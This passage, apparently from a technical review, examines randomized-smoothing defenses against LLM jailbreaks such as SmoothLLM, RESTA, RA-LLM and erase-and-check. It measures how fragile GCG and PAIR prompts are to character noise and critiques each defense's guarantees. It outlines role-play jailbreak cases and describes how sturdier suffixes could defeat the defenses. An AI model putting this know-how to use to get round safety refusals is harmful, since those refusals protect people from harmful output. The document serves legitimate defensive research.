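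This is convincing for a GCG suffix, which has no correct spelling to restore, but less so for a role-play in plain English, because the new words can tell the same story. In one of their examples, a PAIR prompt casts the model as a security expert whose team wants a program that exploits a flaw in a device. After disruption and repair, the prompt still casts the model as a security expert, but the task now comes from a supervisor. Vicuna refused the repaired prompt, but it had also refused the disrupted copy, so the repair did not change the outcome.

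Lin and colleagues also plotted a few attack prompts in the model's representation space before and after processing. The prompts that still worked had moved farther than the ones the defense stopped. If attacks survived mostly because the repair restored them, we would expect the surviving prompts to have moved less. With so few prompts, the plot only weakly suggests that restored attacks aren't the main problem.

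As in RA-LLM, the model answers the original prompt if it passes the vote, so an attack that passes reaches the model at full strength. (The paper's formula has the model answer the bare harmful request at this point. A working defense couldn't do that, because it receives the request and the attack as one prompt.)

### A poem with two requirements

Format requirements show what each method does to a harmless prompt. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the user asks for a poem about missing classes that has four sections labeled "SECTION X" and ends with the exact phrase "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" Without a defense, Vicuna-13B met both requirements. The table shows what happens to them under some of the alterations.

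| Alteration | Section labels | Closing phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Character swaps | A dollar sign replaces the T in "SECTION", and the poem copies it | Garbled in the prompt, missing from the poem |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | Kept | Turned into a question about a refund; the poem uses neither wording |
| Paraphrase by Vicuna | Kept | Kept |
| Synonym | Kept | Turned into "Can I reclaim the funds…", which the poem repeats |
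| Summarize | Lost | Kept |

Character noise makes the exact phrase unreadable. Paraphrasing can be worse, because it can change required wording while leaving a prompt that still looks fine. GPT-3.5 reworded the phrase but kept the instruction to use it exactly, so even a model that followed the new prompt perfectly would have failed the user.

Noise can also degrade the response without changing any of the prompt's requirements. In the same example, patch noise garbled only the first few words of the prompt, yet the poem began with gibberish and had the wrong ending.

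Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing would do both kinds of damage to this prompt. A spell-check would probably restore "SECTION", but the "gVn" in "Can I gVn my money" could come back as "get", "gain" or "give", and a paraphrase might reword the whole phrase. This doesn't affect the user if at least six of ten copies produce some kind of poem, because the model then answers the original instruction. But if too many damaged copies draw refusals, the user gets no poem.

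In an example from Lin and colleagues, the user wants a letter, all in lowercase, asking a friend to vote. The noise apparently deleted the words "all", "ask" and "them", and Vicuna's letter began with a capital. After the repair, the prompt specified "only lowercase letters", and Vicuna complied. This could easily be luck, because the disrupted prompt still mentioned lowercase letters, and the Vicuna model in their tests fails most instructions of this kind even without a defense.

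The example also shows the repair's effect on a copy, but the user gets an answer to the original prompt. For harmless prompts, the repair can therefore help only by preventing mistaken refusals. The quality of the answer comes from the rule in step 4, which would work just as well without the repair. Lin and colleagues tested a version without the repair step but report only its attack success rate, so their results don't show how much of the advantage over SmoothLLM on harmless prompts comes from the repair and how much from the rule.

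### Noise on embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation) adds noise to these embeddings. Hase, Rashid and colleagues presented it at a workshop in December 2024, in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. They hope the noise will disrupt an attack while keeping more of the prompt's meaning than character changes do.

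The defense makes ten noisy copies of the embedded prompt. It alters only the part that the user wrote, since an attacker can't change the developer's own instructions or the fixed text around the conversation. Hase and colleagues tried four kinds of noise. The simplest adds an independent Gaussian random number to each coordinate of an embedding e. This can turn the vector in a new direction, and the direction may carry much of the meaning. "Hard directional" noise therefore changes only the length:

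$$h(e) = e + z_1\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}, \qquad z_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The vector keeps its direction unless $z_1$ is negative and larger in size than the vector's length, in which case the vector reverses. A softer version scales the noise on each coordinate by that coordinate's size, and a fourth kind moves the vector only at right angles to its original direction.

The model then writes one response from all ten copies together. It predicts the most likely next token for each copy, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to every copy, without noise, before the next vote. Suppose the prediction is "I", as the start of a refusal, for six copies and "Sure" for the other four. The response begins with "I", and the next predictions for all ten copies continue from that word, so the first few votes can determine the whole response.

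For this reason, RESTA votes on only the first 20 tokens. The model then continues without voting, using the original, noise-free prompt and the opening it has written. Hase and colleagues rely on the tendency of models to continue as they began, which GCG also exploits. A response that opens with a refusal will probably remain one, even though the model is now reading the intact attack. In the poem example, the model would write the first section label under noise, but the closing phrase would be safe because the model would write it from the clean prompt.

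RESTA needs no judge and no second model to rewrite the prompt. Hase and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an attacker could also target a helper model. But RESTA requires feeding altered embeddings into the model and controlling the choice of each token, which can't be done through an ordinary text interface. Customers of a closed model can add SmoothLLM themselves, but only the company that runs the model could add RESTA.

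### What a faithful rewrite keeps

The better a rewriting method preserves the meaning of harmless prompts, the better it will preserve the meaning of harmful ones. SemanticSmooth prompts the model to keep the original intent. Lin and colleagues write that defenses of this type keep the model helpful but frequently fail to reject harmful prompts.

Less faithful rewrites can help the defense. Ji and colleagues suggest that Summarize works better than SpellCheck against PAIR prompts because it can remove the fictional setting that fools the model, which may then refuse the plainer request. Their examples only partly support this. One PAIR prompt asks for an explanation of mail fraud as part of a story set in a world where crime is legal. The summary leaves out that crime is legal, but it keeps the fictional character and the demand that the answer begin by agreeing.

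Another PAIR prompt casts the model as a detective and asks how a murderer could have made a poisoning look natural. Vicuna refused the summary, which leaves out the detective, but answered its own paraphrase, which kept him. Those results fit the suggestion well, but GPT-3.5's paraphrase also kept the detective, and Vicuna refused it. So removing the story may help, but it isn't always necessary, and small differences in wording can change the result.

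Rewriting often preserves some meaning from a GCG suffix, even though the suffix looks like gibberish. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. In 83 of them, the suffix had become a readable instruction, such as to answer as a poem, in the format of a software test or in a cheerful tone, and in the other 17 it had disappeared. They also showed people one of Vicuna's responses to an original GCG prompt, along with two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced it. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paraphrase therefore seems to recover meaning that the suffix had for the model. It probably loses the exact string of tokens that made the model comply, leaving a harmful request with an odd condition attached, which is much closer to what the model's safety training covered.

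The method depends on the model refusing the plainer request, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it "heavily relies" on the model it protects. Like RA-LLM, it offers little protection against a request that the model would answer even if it were worded plainly.

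## Measurements of how fragile jailbreak prompts are

Every defense described so far fails against an attack that still works after the prompt is perturbed. The most direct way to test for this is to alter prompts that jailbreak a model and count how many still work, leaving out the vote. Robey and colleagues did this with GCG suffixes when they introduced SmoothLLM. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, later did it with GCG and PAIR prompts and measured how the success rate fell with each additional character changed.

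### Noise in a GCG suffix

Robey and colleagues used GCG suffixes made for AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with the attack. They altered 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the characters in each suffix with insert, swap or patch noise, and left the request itself unchanged. The unaltered suffixes jailbroke Vicuna 98% of the time and Llama-2 51% of the time. At nearly every noise level, the alterations cut the success rate by at least half.

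Robey and colleagues also report a much larger drop, to below 1% at a noise level of 10%. In the text they attribute this to insert and patch noise, but in the graph's caption they attribute it to swap noise.

Another result in the same paper fits neither version. With only two copies and 10% noise, the success rates of GCG prompts against SmoothLLM ranged from 2.8% to 39.8%. At this setting, an attack has to work on both copies to succeed, which can't happen more often than it works on one. If the single-copy rate were below 1%, these rates would be below 1% too.

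The two-copy rates also allow a rough estimate of how often one altered copy still works. Let p be the chance that a particular prompt survives one round of noise. It survives two separate rounds with probability p², so the two-copy rate is the average of p² over all prompts. The average of p must then lie between that rate and its square root:

$$\overline{p^2} \;\le\; \overline{p} \;\le\; \sqrt{\overline{p^2}}.$$

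The average is at the lower end if each prompt either always survives or never does, and at the upper end if all prompts are equally fragile.

| Noise at 10% | Vicuna, both copies | Vicuna, one copy (calculated) | Llama-2, both copies | Llama-2, one copy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 19.1% | 19–44% | 2.8% | 3–17% |
| Swap | 13.9% | 14–37% | 3.1% | 3–18% |
| Patch | 39.8% | 40–63% | 11.0% | 11–33% |

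The suffix experiment is only roughly comparable, because SmoothLLM perturbs the whole prompt. Swap and insert noise still reach about 10% of the suffix on average, but a patch can miss it. For the average Llama-2 prompt, a patch misses the suffix about 38% of the time, so two patches both miss about 14% of the time. Those misses alone would let about 7% of the attacks through, which is most of the measured 11%. The same calculation for Vicuna gives 12%, far below the measured 39.8%. Many patches that landed in a Vicuna suffix therefore seem to have left it working.

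The judge may also have inflated these rates, because its keyword rule counts confused replies as jailbreaks, so the suffixes could be more fragile than the table indicates. Robey and colleagues sometimes measured more successful attacks at 20% noise than at lower levels when they used four copies or fewer, and they attribute this to such replies. Still, the claim that one altered copy jailbreaks the model less than 1% of the time is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, and the drop of at least half is safer to rely on.

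### Success against the number of changed characters

Kumarappan and Mehrotra started from 500 harmful prompts and attacked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna with GCG and PAIR. They applied swap and patch noise and measured the attack success rate after k changed characters. The rate fell quickly at first and then leveled off, so for each combination of model, attack and noise they fitted the curve

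$$\text{ASR}(k) = a\,e^{-bk} + c.$$

Here a is the part of the success rate that noise can remove, b is how quickly that part disappears, and c is the part that remains however many characters change. R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a curve accounts for, was above 0.9 in every case.

The paper gives two sets of constants for GCG on Llama-2 but labels them inconsistently. One passage assigns the slower-falling curve to patch noise but refers to the graph for swap noise. The rest of the paper supports assigning that curve to patch noise. Both the proof and the worked example for swap noise use the faster-falling curve, and the authors explain why swap noise should make the curve fall faster and level off lower. The percentages below come from putting values of k into the two formulas.

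| Noise | a | b | c | 1 character | 5 characters | 10 characters | 20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0.292 | 0.376 | 0.013 | 21% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Patch | 0.165 | 0.112 | 0.043 | 19% | 14% | 10% | 6% |

With swap noise, every two additional characters roughly halve the removable part of the success rate. With patch noise this takes about six.

The good fit doesn't show that jailbreaks in general follow an exponential, because a curve with three adjustable constants can fit almost any set of points that falls and then flattens. Kumarappan and Mehrotra write that earlier literature has validated this form, but the work they cite is a 2019 paper on watermarks in neural networks.

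The curves also look unreliable near zero. Swap and patch noise are identical when no characters are changed, so their curves should start at the same success rate. They start at 31% and 21%, both well below the 51% that Robey and colleagues measured on Llama-2. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also report that initial success was generally lower on Vicuna than on Llama-2, which is odd because both Zou and colleagues and Robey and colleagues found that GCG did much better on Vicuna. Perhaps Kumarappan and Mehrotra's suffixes for Vicuna were weaker than usual, or most of the drop in success happened at the first changed character.

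The floor also doesn't establish that some GCG suffixes survive any amount of noise, because errors by the judge could produce it. If each point is based on all 500 prompts, a floor of 1.3% is six or seven prompts, and a judge that mislabeled one harmless response in 75 would produce that floor even if no attack survived. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the floor varies with how the jailbreak detector handles each model's responses. For comparison, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 7% of harmless responses in the test by Chao and colleagues.

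The mathematical guarantee that Robey and colleagues give for SmoothLLM assumes that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it works when fewer than k of its characters change and fails whenever k or more do. Kumarappan and Mehrotra take the gradual decline in these curves as strong evidence that this assumption rarely holds. However, the average can decline gradually even if each suffix has a sharp threshold. If one suffix fails at two changes, another at five and another at twelve, the share still working falls gradually as more characters change.

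The difference between the two kinds of noise is better evidence against the assumption. For a k-unstable suffix, only the number of changed characters should matter, but the fitted rates at ten characters are 2% for scattered changes and 10% for adjacent ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the noise as applied to the suffix, but also say that a patch of adjacent changes sometimes lands outside it. Any patches that did would account for some of the gap.

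### How PAIR prompts differ

PAIR prompts lost their effect more slowly than GCG suffixes, and more of them kept working after many changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute this to GCG suffixes depending on an exact sequence of characters, which they call syntactic fragility, while PAIR prompts persuade the model through their meaning. A few wrong letters rarely change what a sentence means. They conclude that character noise is much less effective against attacks like PAIR.

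The conclusion is plausible, but prompt length could explain part of the difference. The PAIR prompt about mail fraud described earlier has roughly 500 characters, so ten changes affect about 2% of it, but more than 10% of an average GCG suffix. SmoothLLM changes a set percentage of characters, so at a rate of 10% it would change about 50 characters of the PAIR prompt. Plotting results against the number of changed characters therefore makes a long prompt look less fragile than it would at a fixed percentage.

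It is also unclear which characters the experiment counted. The method description refers to noise in adversarial suffixes, but PAIR rewrites the whole request without adding a suffix. The ranking of the two attacks is probably right, but the size of the difference is less certain.

### Why a few characters can break a suffix

One likely reason for this fragility is that models process text as tokens, not characters. Changing one letter in a word usually splits it into different tokens, which removes the token GCG selected for its effect on the model. The number of tokens may also change, which shifts every later token.

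Scattered changes may do more damage than a patch of adjacent changes because they alter more tokens. A 20-token suffix of 95 characters averages nearly five characters per token, so ten scattered swaps would touch about eight tokens, while a patch of ten characters would touch only about three.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the exponential curve with "critical" characters. Suppose each changed character has an independent chance p of hitting one, and a single hit breaks the attack. The attack then survives i changes with probability

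$$(1-p)^i = e^{-bi}, \qquad b = -\ln(1-p).$$

They describe the critical characters as a small subset of the suffix, but their value of b for swap noise gives p = 0.31, which would make nearly a third of the characters critical.

Tokens could reconcile the two. If any change inside a critical token breaks the attack, six critical tokens out of 20 would give a p of about 0.3. Eight randomly chosen tokens would miss all six about 2% of the time, and three would miss them about 32% of the time. At ten characters, the exponential part of the fitted curve, $e^{-bk}$, is 2% for swap noise and 33% for patch noise. The close match may be partly luck, because the calculation uses the average suffix length from Robey and colleagues and doesn't explain why the curves start at different heights. Neither paper tested the token explanation directly. Replacing one whole token while leaving the others intact,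 then comparing the result with that of a typo in the same place, would help isolate the effect.

GCG's search method also helps explain this fragility. In each round, GCG keeps only the best of many one-token variants, so a random change to the final suffix makes it more like the variants the search rejected. A higher loss doesn't always lead to a refusal, but nothing in the search favors suffixes whose close neighbors also work. In this sense, GCG overfits to one exact string. Chao and colleagues found that GCG prompts transfer poorly from Vicuna to GPT-4, which is consistent with this explanation.

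If overfitting contributes to fragility, a suffix that only just succeeds should be easier to break than one that succeeds comfortably. Llama-2 is harder to attack, so its suffixes may succeed by smaller margins. In the two-copy test by Robey and colleagues, swap noise left 14% of the original success on Vicuna and 6% on Llama-2. But Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that success generally fell faster on Vicuna, so this prediction has mixed support at best.

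### Readable instructions inside the gibberish

GCG suffixes can contain readable instructions as well as arbitrary tokens. Among the 100 GCG prompts that Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase, the most common instructions were to use a particular output format (25 prompts) or to answer in the form of computer code (23). Others were to change the tone (17), role-play (10) or use another language (8). Ji and colleagues think formats and code were so common because many AdvBench requests already involve programming.

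In one case, the suffix for a request about identity theft contained fragments related to laughter and mathematics. These fragments apparently influenced both Vicuna's response to the original prompt, which promised a humorous guide based on equations, and its paraphrase of the prompt, which mentioned mathematics and humor.

The matching test described earlier examined this more systematically. People saw two rewritten prompts that made the same harmful request but came from different suffixes, so the request couldn't give the answer away. They chose correctly 74% of the time with paraphrases, 68% with summaries and 62% with spell-checked versions. If people either recognized the match or guessed, they recognized it in about half of the paraphrase cases. That is less than one might expect, given that 83% of paraphrases had readable instructions.

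This finding complicates the explanation based on exact tokens. If a GCG suffix worked only through its readable instruction, we might expect it to withstand typos about as well as a PAIR prompt does. The measured difference suggests that the exact tokens also contribute. Alternatively, the suffix's instruction may be barely legible even before it is perturbed. A role-play often repeats its premise several times, but a suffix may hint at humor with a single word, and one wrong letter could erase the hint. Either explanation would make GCG suffixes fragile, so the fragility measurements can't show which is correct.

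### Fragile attacks and attacks in general

Robey and colleagues tested the fragility of suffixes from one attack, GCG, but their abstract describes adversarially generated prompts in general as brittle to character changes, and the abstract of the 2025 journal version repeats this claim. The PAIR results already show that the claim is too strong. More importantly, all these experiments altered prompts that the attacker had no reason to make robust. GCG optimizes a suffix to work exactly as written, and PAIR stops as soon as a prompt succeeds. The results show how robust the prompts found by these searches tend to be, but they don't rule out sturdier suffixes.

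Zou and colleagues' results give a reason to expect sturdier suffixes. The suffix they optimized over many requests at once also worked on nearly all new requests for Vicuna. An attacker could similarly search for a suffix that works on many noisy copies of a prompt, though this search may be harder and may not succeed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude such attackers from their analysis by assuming that the attack doesn't adapt to the noisy copies.

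Harmful prompts also aren't necessarily fragile. If a model would answer a harmful request worded plainly, it will probably still answer when the request contains a few typos. Noise helps as a defense only when an attack depends on details that an ordinary prompt doesn't need.

The fitted constants also may not apply to newer models. Kumarappan and Mehrotra revised their paper in March 2026, but both of their models date from 2023, and they advise refitting the curve for each model and attack. A newer model may split the same text into different tokens. It may also read misspelled text better, which would help it follow a damaged role-play but could also help it recognize and refuse a damaged harmful request.

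## What the mathematical guarantees prove

Robey and colleagues give SmoothLLM a mathematical guarantee as well as test results. For k-unstable suffixes, which fail once k or more characters change, they calculate the defense success probability (DSP), the chance that the whole defense returns a response that isn't a jailbreak. They first find α, the chance that one altered copy of the prompt fails to jailbreak the model, and then calculate how often a vote over N such copies gives the correct result.

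### The chance that one copy fails

For a request G and a suffix S that together jailbreak the model, k-instability means

$$\text{JB}\big(\text{LLM}([G;S'])\big) = 0 \iff d_H(S,S') \ge k,$$

where $d_H$ is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ.

Under this assumption, an altered copy is harmless exactly when the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix. Swap noise picks M of the prompt's m characters, where M is qm rounded down, and $m_S$ of the m characters belong to the suffix. The number of picks that land in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, such as the number of red balls in a handful from a mixed bag:

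$$\Pr[X=i] = \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{M}.$$

A pick doesn't always change the character, because the replacement comes from the whole alphabet of v characters and matches the old one with probability 1/v. If i picks land in the suffix, let $C_i$ be the number that really change a character. It behaves like the number of heads in i flips of a biased coin that lands heads with probability 1 − 1/v, so

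$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)} \Pr[X=i]\;\Pr[C_i \ge k], \qquad C_i \sim \text{Binomial}\big(i,\, 1-\tfrac{1}{v}\big).$$

(The paper prints M instead of $m_S$ in the first binomial coefficient. This must be a slip, because the probabilities would then not add up to 1. Kumarappan and Mehrotra print the standard form.)

For the average GCG prompt against Llama-2, m is 168 and the alphabet has 100 characters. The suffix length is 96 in the paper's list of parameters but 95 in its main text; the figures here use 96. If k is 8 and q is 10%, the chance that at least eight of the 16 characters picked are in the suffix is 0.809. Because some swaps reproduce the original character, α is slightly lower, at 0.795.

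At q = 5%, SmoothLLM selects only eight characters, so all eight must land in the suffix and change. The probability of this, α, is 0.0092, about 86 times smaller than at q = 10%.

### What the vote adds

With the margin at 1/2, SmoothLLM returns a harmless response if at least half the copies are harmless. Each copy gets its own independent noise, so the number of harmless copies, H, also behaves like a count of heads, now in N flips with probability α of heads:

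$$\text{DSP} = \Pr[H \ge N/2], \qquad \Pr[H=h] = \binom{N}{h}\,\alpha^{h}(1-\alpha)^{N-h}.$$

Ten copies and k = 8 give these results:

| q | Characters picked | α | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 0.009 | 0.00000002 |
| 6% | 10 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| 7% | 11 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 8% | 13 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 9% | 15 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 16 | 0.795 | 0.993 |

The defense goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success as the noise level q rises by a few percentage points. The switch happens at roughly q = k/$m_S$ (8.3% in this example), where the average number of suffix characters picked for perturbation reaches k.

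The DSP rises with q, but it rises with N only if α is high enough. As N grows, the share of harmless copies settles near α, so if α is below 1/2, harmful copies become more likely to form the majority. Robey and colleagues describe the DSP as rising with both N and q, without this condition.

| Copies | DSP if α = 0.3 | DSP if α = 0.795 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.891 |
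| 5 | 0.16 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.993 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.987 |

A tie counts in the defense's favor, so even numbers of copies look better than odd ones, and two copies always beat one. But when α is below 1/2, the DSP falls as the number of copies increases through the odd numbers, or through the even numbers from two upward. Apart from the effect of ties, adding copies to compensate for too little noise therefore makes SmoothLLM less effective.

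Robey and colleagues also derive α for patch noise, where the outcome depends mostly on whether the block of altered characters falls inside the suffix. In the same example, α is 0.58 at q = 10%, and ten copies give a DSP of 0.80. At q = 5%, α is still 0.51, compared with 0.009 for swap noise. A block of eight characters often fits entirely inside the suffix, but eight scattered characters almost always include at least one in the request.

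### A guarantee for one suffix

The DSP depends strongly on k. At q = 5% with swap noise and ten copies, it is practically 1 for k = 2, about 0.66 for k = 5 and practically 0 for k = 8. Robey and colleagues plot the DSP for these three values, which they chose as illustrations. They did not measure k for any actual suffix.

Measuring it exactly would be infeasible because a 96-character suffix has about 10²⁷ variants with exactly eight changes, and the definition requires all of them to fail, along with every variant with more changes.

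Taken literally, the condition probably never holds for a suffix as long as GCG's. It rules out any other working suffix of the same length that differs in k or more places, but GCG's search is random, so separate runs will usually produce quite different suffixes. The calculation still works because it only requires randomly altered suffixes to fail, which is a much weaker condition than the one in the definition.

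The definition covers changes only to the suffix, but SmoothLLM also alters the request, and the proof does not account for that damage. This should usually make the guarantee understate the protection, since an attacker gains little from a garbled request. With the keyword judge, the guarantee can instead overstate the protection, because a confused reply counts as a jailbreak no matter how many characters of the suffix have changed.

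The more important limit is that SmoothLLM's guarantee applies to one attack prompt at a time, because its formula starts from that prompt's k. Anyone who has the prompt can run the defense on it a thousand times and measure the DSP directly. The formula gives no lower bound on the DSP for a prompt the attacker hasn't written yet. By contrast, the radius that Cohen and colleagues calculate for a photograph covers every smaller change, including ones that no attacker has tried.

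A suffix that withstands more character changes has a larger k. If the attacker in the example finds a suffix with k = 12 instead of 8, then α at q = 10% falls from 0.795 to 0.096, and the DSP with ten copies falls from 0.993 to 0.001. The only mathematical limit on k is the length of the suffix.

The formula derives α from k by counting and uses no responses from the model, so the result also isn't a statistical bound on observed responses, such as a Clopper-Pearson interval, which estimates a proportion from a sample. Robey and colleagues call the setting simplified and use the result to guide the choice of N and q. It works reasonably well for that purpose because it shows why q has to be high enough for a vote to be worth taking. One of their captions uses the phrase "certified robustness", which suggests a stronger guarantee than the result gives.

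### Letting some altered copies succeed

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the sharp cutoff with a probability. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if

$$\Pr\big[\text{JB}(\text{LLM}(Q)) = 1 \;\big|\; d_H(S,S') \ge k\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where Q is a randomly altered prompt and S′ is its suffix. Once the noise has changed at least k characters, the attack may still succeed, but with probability at most ε. Setting ε to 0 gives back the useful half of the original condition, and because the probability refers only to random noise, other working suffixes no longer violate it.

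Nothing in this definition says how often an attack survives fewer than k changes. In the cautious version of their bound, Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that it always does, which gives

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\Pr[X=i].$$

The second step, from α to the DSP, is the same as before. (The bound ignores swaps that reproduce the old character, but these make almost no difference.)

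In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization running Llama-2 wants a defense success probability (DSP) of at least 95% against GCG and chooses ε = 0.05. Their fitted curve for attack success under swap noise falls to 5% at 5.49 changed characters, so they set k to 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including 100 in the suffix. With q at 10%, the noise selects 24 of the 240. They conclude that ten copies are "typically sufficient".

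Ten copies are more than enough. On average, ten of the 24 picks land in the suffix, and at least six do with probability 0.978. Multiplying by 0.95 puts α at 0.929 or more. One copy falls just short of the target, but the DSP is at least 99.5% with two copies, 98.6% with three, and 99.998% with ten. The accompanying graph uses k = 8 instead of 6, and two copies still reach 96.8%.

I would not read this as a reason to run only two copies, because the value of ε is doubtful. Each suffix has its own ε by definition, but the fitted curve is an average over many prompts. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, in which case ten copies would stop practically every attack. It could also mean that 5% of the suffixes always survive and the rest never do, in which case the defense would stop 95% of attacks whether it ran ten copies or a thousand.

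 The fitted curve would look the same either way. Running many noisy copies of each prompt separately would tell the two apart.

The version for patch noise has a worse problem. With the lengths in this case, a patch can start at 217 positions, and from 117 of them it misses the suffix entirely, so the cautious assumption would give a very low α. Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead use the fitted curve to estimate how often the attack fails when fewer than k characters change. Their curve for patch noise starts at a success rate of 21%, so the formula counts the defense as stopping 79% of the copies whose suffix is intact, even though a suffix that jailbreaks the model does so when it is intact.

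This has a large effect on the result. For patch noise, they suggest k = 10 and ε = 0.10. With the lengths above, their formula gives an α of 0.84 and, with ten copies, a DSP of 99.8%. If the copies with an intact suffix count as jailbreaks, α drops to 0.41 and the DSP to 40%.

### A threshold for any majority vote

Lin and colleagues leave open why a copy fails and ask how large α must be for the vote to work. Their theorem for Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing applies to any defense that takes a majority vote over independent copies. (They define α as the chance that a copy draws a refusal.) To reach a DSP of at least 1 − ε, they require

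$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}.$$

Here ε is the acceptable failure rate of the whole defense, not of one altered copy as in the previous result.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random outcomes is likely to stray from its expected value. If the expected share of refusals is far enough above 1/2, the actual share will rarely fall below 1/2. The proof starts from the two-sided form of the inequality, which would give ln(2/ε), then switches to ln(1/ε) without explanation. The one-sided form gives ln(1/ε) directly, which justifies the theorem as stated.

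Lin and colleagues describe the bound as "tight". It is easy to check, because the binomial formula that Robey and colleagues had already published gives the exact answer. For a DSP of 95%, the two compare as follows:

| Copies | α required by the theorem | α actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

With ten copies, an α of 0.89 would actually give a DSP of 99.97%. With fewer than six copies, the theorem can't guarantee a DSP of 95%, because that would require an α above 1. This includes the two-copy setting that Lin and colleagues recommend when speed matters. As N grows, the α required by the theorem and the α actually needed both approach 1/2, but the theorem's margin above 1/2 stays about one and a half times as large as necessary. The bound is therefore valid but too loose to help someone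 choose N. The theorem's wording, "it is required that", is also misleading, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A guarantee of this kind still needs a reason to believe that α is high. Lin and colleagues assume that α grows with the perturbation rate at least as fast as a straight line, α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, and call L a Lipschitz constant. With α(0) = 0, the theorem then gives a minimum noise level:

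$$q \ge \frac{1}{2L}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}\right).$$

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it would give an upper bound on α. This argument needs a lower bound, which is a separate assumption and can easily fail. In the SmoothLLM example with k = 8, α is exactly zero until q reaches about 4.8%, enough to select eight characters. No straight line that rises from zero stays below that curve, so L would have to be 0 and the required noise would be infinite.

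The argument that adding a repair step should beat SmoothLLM also relies on k changes being enough to break the attack. Rewriting changes the prompt further, so less noise should be needed to reach k changes. This assumes that every change made by the rewrite takes the prompt further from the original attack, but a spell-checker that corrects a damaged word brings it closer.

### Guarantees that cover every inserted string

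Two other defenses have guarantees closer in form to the one for images. These guarantees start from the unmodified harmful request and cover every string of a given length that an attacker might add to it.

Cao and colleagues prove one for RA-LLM, which deletes a share p of the tokens from each copy and rejects the prompt if the share of refusals exceeds t. Suppose the request has L tokens and the attacker inserts a block of A tokens anywhere in it. Each copy keeps K = (1 − p)(L + A) tokens. The chance that at least one of the attacker's tokens survives is

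$$c = 1 - \binom{L}{K}\bigg/\binom{L+A}{K}.$$

RA-LLM makes copies of a prompt, randomly drops a fraction p of the tokens from each, and rejects the prompt if the model refuses more than a fraction t of the copies. An attack cannot affect the response to a copy in which none of its tokens survive. Replacing meaningless padding with an attack of the same length therefore lowers the refusal rate by at most c, the probability that at least one attack token survives in a copy. If the refusal rate with padding is above t + c wherever the padding is inserted, RA-LLM will reject every such attack, given enough copies. The request must also be long enough to fill a shortened copy by itself, which means L ≥ A(1 − p)/p, where L and A are the lengths of the request and the attack in tokens.

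At RA-LLM's default settings, where p is 0.3 and t is 0.2, c is so large that the guarantee covers at most one inserted token. A single inserted token survives 70% of the time, so c is 0.7 and the model would have to refuse more than 90% of the shortened copies. With two inserted tokens, the chance that both are dropped is below 9%, which puts t + c above 1.1, and a refusal rate can't exceed 1.

GCG normally uses a 20-token suffix. The chance that random deletion removes all 20 tokens from one copy is less than one in 28 billion. For the theorem to cover a suffix of this length, RA-LLM would have to delete more than 92% of each prompt, which would leave hardly any harmful request recognizable. The bound is weak because it treats an attack as fully effective if even one of its tokens survives. RA-LLM could do much better in practice if losing a few tokens usually breaks the attack, but its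 success would then depend again on the attack being fragile, which the theorem doesn't establish.

Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in erase-and-check by trying the deletions systematically. Against suffixes, the procedure deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum of d, and its safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version. If the attacker's suffix has at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The procedure therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the plain request:

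$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\text{suffix})\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big] \quad \text{for every suffix of at most } d \text{ tokens}.$$

The inequality holds even for suffixes that no one has found yet, however well they withstand perturbation. The guarantee is also easy to calculate, because it requires only the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, measured without any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench. Llama 2, prompted to classify text as harmful or not, caught 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned for the task, caught all 120 of its test requests.

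When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter alone, 12-token suffixes reduced its detection rate to zero. The same suffixes can't get past the full procedure as long as it deletes up to d tokens and d is at least 12, because the filter then also checks the request without them.

RandEC, a faster variant that checks only a random sample of the shortened versions, loses the guarantee. If it samples 30% of them, it has a 30% chance of checking the exact original request. It still detected more than 90% of the GCG prompts in testing, presumably because the filter also recognized requests with part of the suffix still attached. That result applies only to the suffixes tested, just as SmoothLLM's DSP applies only to a single suffix.

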